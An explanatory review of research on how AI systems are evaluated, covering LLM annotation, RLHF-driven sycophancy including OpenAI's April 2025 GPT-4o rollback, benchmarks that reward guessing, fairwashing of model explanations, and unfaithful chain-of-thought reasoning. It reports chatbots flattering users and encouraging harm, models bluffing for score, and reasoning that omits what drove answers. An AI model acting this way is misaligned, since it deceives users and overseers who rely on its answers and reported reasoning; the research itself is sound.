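Newer models look better when compared with people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them and 13 models labelled the texts independently, using the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where the three people agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61 on a scale corrected for chance. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, agreement among the people fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

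The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the people did, which suggests that many apparent errors come from ambiguous texts or unclear rules. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that tasks with high human agreement were no safer for models. The two results are compatible because the first compares texts within a task and the second compares whole tasks, and because Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which their human labellers disagreed.

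Nakamura and colleagues set a fairly low standard, because the three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably agree more. The researchers also tested 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did. The facts-and-rules experiment relied entirely on crowd workers, so its results warrant some caution.

Even a model whose labels match people's may not be following the written rule. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by attaching definitions to the wrong category names. If the codebook defined a "rally" as a march, for example, a model that followed it would label a report of a march as a "rally". On news reports about protests, a small version of Mistral followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original meanings 56% of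 the time. Further training on human-labelled examples made models keep to the original meanings more often in all six tests, but follow the new definitions more often in only one.

The models in this test were small, and people might also struggle with a codebook that calls a march a rally. But organisations give ordinary words special meanings. If a company narrows its definition of "hate speech", a model may keep applying the usual one, and it would still look accurate when tested against old labels.

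Human coders can depend on unwritten rules as well. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for deciding whether politicians are claiming credit for the results of European summits. The original coders reached agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, probably because the first team had settled some questions without writing down the answers.

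Tai and Li suggest that when a model's label differs from a human's, researchers should read a few of the disputed texts alongside the codebook. The model may not have followed a clear rule, the rule may be unclear, or the human label may be wrong. They tried this on two codebooks, rewrote the unclear rules they found, and reduced the corresponding errors on new texts.

Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote one of their codebooks, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. Two of the older, smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

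## Chatbots trained on people's approval

Chatbot developers often ask labellers for a general judgement, such as which of two replies is better, rather than giving them a codebook with rules to apply. A labeller may prefer a reply because it is correct or because it flatters them, and the label does not record the reason. A chatbot trained on such labels can therefore learn to agree with people when it should correct them, which researchers call sycophancy.

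### From a preference to a reward

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for feedback on the budget for a café he wants to open, and the budget leaves out rent. The chatbot produces two replies, one that praises the plan and one that points out the missing rent. A labeller who skims both replies prefers the praise.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe how developers train a chatbot on such preferences. They collect many comparisons and use them to train a separate model, called a preference model or reward model, which gives any reply a score. A common formula turns the scores of two replies, a and b, into a prediction of what people will prefer:

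chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the reward model starts by giving both café replies a score of 1, it predicts a 50% chance that the labeller will prefer the praise. Since the labeller did prefer it, training raises that reply's score and lowers the other's. Once the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance is 73%. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no person has read.

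The developer then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers can also use ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs-up, or have another AI model make some of the comparisons.

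The café label accurately records which reply the labeller preferred, but it is a poor guide to which reply was true or would do the man more good. The reward model learns only from that preference, so a better algorithm would just make the chatbot better at winning approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people a week were using OpenAI's ChatGPT. That month the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025.

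OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on information it has about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

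The weight of each signal matters as much as the signal itself. In a made-up example, the reply praising the café budget scores 0.4 for correctness and 0.9 for approval, and the honest reply about the rent scores 0.9 and 0.5. If correctness counts for 70% of the reward and approval for 30%, the honest reply wins by 0.78 to 0.55. If correctness counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the praise wins by 0.70 to 0.66, and the chatbot learns to praise the budget even though the definition of correctness hasn't changed.

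Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two replies users prefer. The trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, so it could not show whether the replies users liked were good for them. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

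Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Despite these impressions, the company released the update, which had good test results, because the trial users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT celebrated the user's hunger.

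By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI's accounts are direct evidence of what the company changed, what its tests found and why it released the model. OpenAI was less certain about what made the model sycophantic. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would have tested their effect directly.

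The company had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking one, even when users in a trial like the model. In its earlier post, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may be a better proxy for what is good for people, since the café owner would presumably be less satisfied once the rent was due. But it still measures approval, and some people may stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

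### How much people prefer agreement

Researchers had warned about this well before 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers. Meta's LLaMA 2 was up to 27% less accurate when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. These models are long out of date, but the researchers also examined the preference data behind such systems.

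"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in each of which a labeller had chosen between two replies. GPT-4 described how the replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and the paper then estimated how each feature affected the labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful replies.

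In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often appropriate, as when the user says that Paris is the capital of France. They therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

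The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. A negative figure means that they preferred the less agreeable reply more often.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
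| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Labellers in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People's preference for agreement was weak overall, and much of it was for agreement with claims that deserved it. The exception is the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where people voted on replies to their own messages. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings also come from people judging replies to their own messages, so Chatbot Arena is probably the closest comparison to OpenAI's new signal. No models were trained on the three datasets in the study, so its results cannot show how sycophantic a chatbot trained on them would become.

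### Other sources of sycophancy

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. In all nine comparisons, the model trained only on examples had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

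The models also saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in the imitation stage as in preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples may be more to blame than people's preferences. But many of the example replies came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so people's approval may have shaped the small models indirectly. The study also doesn't test what happens when a company adds users' ratings to the reward, as OpenAI did.

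Instructions to an AI judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 pairs of criteria, with one set in each pair promoting a value and the other its opposite. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference was small but appeared in all 20 pairs. The researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and when they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

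The same study supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When 14 models received a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to the user's apparent views, not just to the presence of a profile. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The profiles were synthetic, and newer models have replaced most of those tested, so these figures don't show how often today's chatbots flatter their users.

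Models were also more likely to agree inappropriately with the users who most needed correcting. When given no user profile, they did so for 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

### Effects on users

Yang and colleagues cite experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In one, sycophantic chatbots made people less inclined to treat others considerately and more dependent on the chatbot. In another, the chatbots misled novices who were trying to solve problems. In a third, they made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. These effects are a reason to treat sycophancy as more than a matter of taste, because a user who enjoys a conversation and gives it a thumbs-up may still leave with worse judgement.

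### The case for asking people

Training on approval data has also made chatbots much more useful. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which human feedback improved replies, as judged by other people. That evidence is partly circular, because people's approval is used both to train the chatbots and to test them. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training with human feedback and related methods also reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

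People can often recognise a better answer even when they could not have written it. In another of Sharma and colleagues' experiments, crowd workers usually preferred replies that corrected a misconception and explained why it was wrong to replies that endorsed it, although less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers could not look anything up, so some of their mistakes probably came from not knowing the facts rather than from a liking for flattery. OpenAI likewise found thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

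People's approval also has no clear replacement. For many requests, such as advice on a difficult letter, no database holds the right answer. Developers could rely on their own judgement or on an AI judge, but someone would still have to decide what a good reply is.

A more promising approach is to improve the judging. Sharma and colleagues tested how much this could help by having a reward model pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which always preferred the truth, would have done so only about 25% of the time. So in most of the cases where the reward model picked a sycophantic reply, a truthful one was available. Adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model read improved its choices, but they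 were still far worse than the perfect judge's.

Other remedies change the chatbot. Researchers have trained models on artificial examples in which the right reply disagrees with the user. They have also looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies sycophancy and subtracted it while the model writes. When Yang and colleagues tried this on 20 prompts, sycophancy in their three models fell by 5 to 11 points on a 100-point scale, but only one of the reductions was clearly larger than chance would explain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting preferences from a more representative group of people and not giving the chatbot user profiles when a task calls for factual correction.

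### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also decide what counts as a good answer when they choose how to score a test. Most tests of chatbots give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason chatbots keep producing hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a reply containing errors.

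Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being correct. If a wrong answer costs nothing, the expected score for guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which is better than the zero points for "I don't know" unless the model has no chance at all. If each wrong answer costs L points, the expected score becomes

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). The table shows what happens to a model that is 25% sure of its answer and one that is 80% sure.

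| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if 25% sure | Expected score if 80% sure | Worth guessing if more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0% sure |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 50% sure |
| 3 | −2.00 | 0.20 | 75% sure |
| 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 | 90% sure |

The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares the paper's title, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

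| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini wins by two points on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a tenth of a point, the newer model would win by 19.4 to 16.5 on a 100-question test. With a one-point penalty, the newer model would score −4 and o4-mini −51. Even the newer model, which was more cautious, guessed so often that it would then score lower than a model that answered nothing.

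The penalty for a wrong answer has to depend on what the model is used for. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for the weight a lift can carry could kill someone. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that tests state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when an error would do little harm and otherwise decline to answer. The paper also recommends changing the popular tests, because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

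The 2026 paper gives an example of how accuracy scores can discourage a remedy. The researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if the two responses were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced correct ones, so a company choosing between versions by accuracy would have rejected the more reliable one.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model trained to predict text will make some errors even if every statement in its training data is true, so scoring is not the original source of hallucinations. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, and the scoring rule matters at this stage. Their argument is mostly about incentives, and they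 don't measure how much of the guessing by any company's models comes from the tests the company uses.

Changing the reward during training seems to help. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for answering correctly. It then declined to answer 55% of the questions on one test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. On its own, that reward would give full marks to a model that never answered. A smaller reward for declining avoids this problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

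According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), labellers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, a reward model trained on their choices will reward bluffing, even when the developer's own tests penalise it.

### How often a leading model guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses to measure guessing. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor.

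GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than its predecessor. The company attributed a large jump in the model's score on the test mainly to this drop in guessing, and partly to a modest increase in accuracy. The model still gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to about half of the questions it didn't get right.

A model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 30, giving 15 wrong answers. Another answers only 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 30% of the other 70. Its rate is lower, but it gives 21 wrong answers.

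## Explanations that fit some groups worse than others

A bank can choose a sensible target, label its data carefully and still give people a false account of why its model refused them a loan. Many models are black boxes, either because they are too complicated for people to follow or because their owners keep them secret. Developers often explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four popular ways of doing this and found that the simpler model often imitated the black box more closely for some groups of people than for others.

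### How an explaining model is built

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from a man with a modest income. LIME creates many imaginary applicants who resemble him, some with a little more income and some with a little less debt, and runs them through the bank's model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to those most like him. If income has a large weight in the formula, the explanation lists income as an important reason.

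SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, using a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose a model gives applicants a 60% chance of approval on average, but gives a woman with a good income and large debts a 50% chance. SHAP estimates what the model would predict from only some of the facts about her, such as 70% from her income alone and 30% from her debts alone. Her income raises the prediction by 10 points if it is added first (60% to 70%) and by 20 points if it is added after her debts (30% to 50%), so SHAP assigns income the average, 15 points. Her debts lower the prediction by 30 points if they are added first and by 20 points if they are added second, for an average of 25. The average prediction plus these two contributions equals her prediction (60 + 15 − 25 = 50).

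A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate an entire black-box model. The developer runs many cases through the black box, records its outputs, and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. Because the surrogate learns from the black box's decisions rather than from what happened to the borrowers, a good surrogate also copies the black box's mistakes.

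All these methods leave a lot to the developer. With LIME, the developer decides how many imaginary applicants to create and how much they can differ from the real one. With SHAP, the developer chooses which people to compare the applicant with. Suppose a model adds one point for every $1,000 of income and subtracts one for every $1,000 of debt. A man earns $30,000 and owes $10,000. If the average applicant earns $40,000 and also owes $10,000, SHAP attributes the man's low score entirely to his income. If the developer compares him only with people in his town, who earn $30,000 and owe $4,000 on average, SHAP attributes it entirely to his debts. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) produced a similar switch in a simulation by changing only the comparison group.

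The developer also decides how many inputs an explanation shows and in what form. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 160 online workers, in which the style of explanation affected which fairness problems people noticed. Some styles better exposed bias in the whole model, and others better exposed unfair treatment of a particular person.

### Two ways to measure the gap

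The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which the explaining model gives the same answer as the original. Suppose an explaining model agrees with the original for 95% of 800 men and 75% of 200 women. Its overall fidelity is high, at (760 + 150) / 1,000 = 91%, but it gives a different answer from the original for a quarter of the women.

Balagopalan and colleagues define two fidelity gaps:

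maximum gap from the average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

mean gap between groups = average difference in fidelity across all pairs of groups

In this example, the first gap is 91 − 75 = 16 percentage points. The second is 95 − 75 = 20 points, because there is only one pair.

### The audit

The researchers used four datasets that are common in research on fairness.

| What the model predicts | People | Groups compared |
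|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Men and women |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Men and women |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Two racial groups |

They trained two black boxes on each dataset, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs. They used half of the data to train the black boxes, another 30% to train the explaining models, and the remaining 20% for tuning and testing.

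The researchers used LIME and SHAP to explain individual predictions. To explain the whole model, they used a small decision tree and an additive model as surrogates. The additive model is the general type used for Amsterdam's Smart Check. The table shows the gaps for the neural networks in percentage points. Each cell gives the maximum gap from the average, then the mean gap between groups.

| What the model predicts | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
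|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their results as gaps of up to 7% between groups, and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. But in the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, much more than the 7% in their summary. Most of the gaps for intensive care and reoffending were only a point or two.

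The explanations sometimes fitted the larger group worse. With two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the people. In the income data, the first gap (6.9) is about a third of the second (20.6), so the better-served group made up about a third of the people. Women make up about a third of this dataset, which means that LIME's explanations fitted men worse.

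LIME's gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, at most 2 points from the average. This may be because LIME's formula also adds up weighted inputs.

SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its contributions always add up to the prediction. But the intensive-care model has 49 inputs, and few people want to read an explanation that lists them all. When the researchers limited the number of inputs, SHAP's explanations also became less faithful for some groups than for others, and LIME's gaps widened. A developer who shortens an explanation to make it easier to read may therefore make it less accurate for one group in particular.

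### Why the gaps arise, and what retraining fixed

One likely cause is that a simple formula fits some parts of the data poorly. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out that smaller groups often provide few examples to learn from. These groups may also have combinations of circumstances for which the black box follows a rule too complicated for any straight line to match.

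Another possible cause is that the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, even when the developer leaves that out. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the intensive-care models with ten inputs that revealed little about a patient's sex, the surrogates' fidelity gaps fell to 0.6 points or less. However, gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees when the researchers measured how well the surrogate ranked patients rather than how often it gave the same answer as the model.

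They then tried to reduce the gaps by changing how they trained the explaining models. For LIME, they trained each formula once, found the examples it got wrong, and trained it again with more weight on those. This reduced the gaps for neural networks in three of the four datasets, but not in the one on reoffending. Only the improvement for income was statistically significant, and only by a lenient standard. For decision trees, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This made little difference in most cases and widened the gap for one of the intensive-care models.

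Making the black box fairer helped more. After the researchers trained the bar-exam model to treat racial groups more equally, the decision tree's mean gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the ranking gap was still 7 points. When they brought the model's predicted pass rates close to equal across groups, it predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, which would make it useless for admissions.

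Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. They kept average fidelity at 85% and varied the gap in fidelity between men and women. Larger gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer made the right decision. The simulation implied that unfair explanations alone would cause more than 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply each year in the United States.

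That is about one applicant in 300. No real officer took part, and the researchers drew their assumptions about how explanations influence people from studies of a different task. They call for tests with real users.

### How an explanation can hide bias

People sometimes inspect an explaining model to find out whether the original treats groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple theorem about when this works. Let B be the black box's output for a person, E the explaining model's output, and e the error, so that E = B + e. Averaging each side over two groups and subtracting gives

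gap in the explanation = gap in the black box + (average error for group 1 − average error for group 2)

Suppose a model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, a gap of 20 points. The explaining model's average error is −5 points for group 1 and +5 points for group 2. It therefore shows approval rates of 55% and 45%, and the gap appears to be

20 + (−5 − 5) = 10 points,

or half its real size. If the error were −5 points for both groups, the gap would still appear to be 20.

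The direction of the errors matters. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and the black box approves 20 more people in group 1 than in group 2. The explaining model turns five of group 1's approvals into refusals and five of group 2's refusals into approvals. It agrees with the black box 95% of the time for both groups, so an audit of agreement rates would find no fidelity gap. But the explaining model would hide half of the disparity in approvals.

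In the audit, errors of this kind were fairly small. The difference in average error was at most 2 points where there were two groups, and at most 4.9 points for the bar exam. But the methods were not designed to make the black boxes look fair, and a developer might try to do that.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could do this. Its program searches for short lists of rules that imitate a black-box model, penalising each list for disagreeing with the model and for treating groups differently. In one test, a model of the same income data predicted high incomes for a larger share of men than women, with a gap of 13 percentage points. The program found a list of rules that agreed with the model 90.8% of the time but had a gap of only 5.8 points. When inputs were ranked by importance, being male came second for the model and last for the rules.

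The result was weaker for reoffending, where the chosen rules matched the model only 74.8% of the time. But explaining a single decision is easier for a company. For every woman in the study whom the income model had rejected, the program could find rules that gave her the same result and showed no disparity among people similar to her.

### When methods disagree

Ordinary explanation methods often disagree, so a developer can get a different explanation without a special program. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and towards approval under another.

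The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is an input. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, while two methods that score individual pixels had almost no agreement.

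Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which explanation they would rely on when two methods disagreed. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many comparisons involve methods that calculate different things, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. For example, LIME estimates how the prediction changes near one applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. The paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same inputs and comparison points before treating a disagreement as a fault. A method that gives different results on repeated runs with identical settings has a more serious problem.

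*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that explanation methods can agree and all be wrong. This is a reason for caution about the proposal in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) to train models so that different methods agree about them more often.

The differences still matter to someone who is denied a loan and receives only one explanation. Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative settings, where everyone wants to understand the model, and adversarial ones, where the person giving the explanation has an interest in how it looks. A developer looking for a bug can run several methods and learn something from each, while a bank facing a complaint can do the same and hand over the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

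The bank would have many explanations to choose from. Besides listing important inputs, it could say what would have changed the decision, such as an extra $5,000 of income. In a standard set of German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different explanations of this kind for each applicant. On a breast cancer dataset, they found that SHAP's explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for a model trained on random labels. A sensible-looking explanation may therefore reveal very little about whether the model works.

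### Choosing the model for its explanation

An explanation can also change when the developer keeps the explanation method but changes the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different models that made the same prediction for the same person across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the top three inputs in the models' explanations differed by at least one, and in 8% they had none in common. Sex might be in the top three for only one model, so a fairness check would raise a concern about that model and not the other. Such differences don't mean that an explanation is faulty, because the models can reach the same answer in different ways.

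In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested how easily someone could exploit this. For each of 23 datasets, they trained an ordinary model and noted its most important input. They then let a standard program try other models for an hour and looked for more accurate ones whose top three inputs did not include it. A company could use this method to claim that its decisions barely depended on, say, an applicant's age, and defend its choice of model by pointing to the better accuracy.

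The trick failed on about a third of the datasets, at least in the time available. On another third or so, almost every more accurate model had different top inputs. The researchers also built a program that searched for models that were accurate and had the desired explanation. On the vulnerable datasets, it found one in six minutes on average.

Some models trained on heart disease data reversed the apparent effect of a patient's height while improving accuracy. An honest analyst could also end up with one of these models and report its explanation as a discovery about heart disease.

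*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a way to measure the risk. The method takes all the models that perform about equally well and finds the input that most often ranks among a model's most important inputs. If that input ranks among the most important in 40% of the models, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means all the models share at least one important input, and a score close to 1 means a developer could find a model to support almost any explanation. Calculating the score requires access to the alternative models, which a rejected applicant would not have.

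### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should avoid most of these problems by using models that people can read. A points system, for example, doesn't need a second model to imitate it, so it has no fidelity gap. Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

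*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) responds to the usual objection to readable models, which is that black boxes are more accurate. It argues that most people never try to build a readable model, and that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to use one. A bank that wants to use a neural network could first build a points system and measure how much accuracy it would lose by using that instead.

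Bordt and colleagues agree with much of this. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that has tested this when the developer has something to hide. They also warn that banning black boxes could hold back innovation in areas such as health care, and they consider post-hoc explanations useful where everyone shares a goal. They recommend that someone investigating a company ignore its explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

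Making a model readable also doesn't fix a bad target or bad labels. Amsterdam's Smart Check was readable, and it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. A developer can also pick whichever of several readable models gives the most flattering reasons. But those reasons would be the ones the system actually uses, so a critic could argue with them.

Popoola and Sheppard go further than Bordt and colleagues. They argue that a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that the model's reasoning is fair, because a developer could build a model that behaves well on the auditor's test cases and differently on real ones. This is a strong argument against treating a good explanation as proof of fairness. It does not show that most explanations mislead people, since it depends on a model designed to deceive.

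They recommend building fairness into training for decisions about credit, health, jobs and criminal justice, instead of relying on explanations afterwards. The studies they surveyed use different datasets and measures, so their results are hard to compare. No existing measure captures whether people in different groups can understand an explanation and act on it. For example, advice to earn $15,000 more may accurately reflect the model but be useless to the person who receives it.

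### What chatbots write about their own reasoning

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output, and this written reasoning may be plausible without being faithful. Readers may still take it for a record of how the model reached its answer, because it comes from the model itself rather than from a separate method.

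In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a comment that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. Further training on getting answers right made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

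Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no artificial hint has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions or no to both, and supported each answer with a different argument. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

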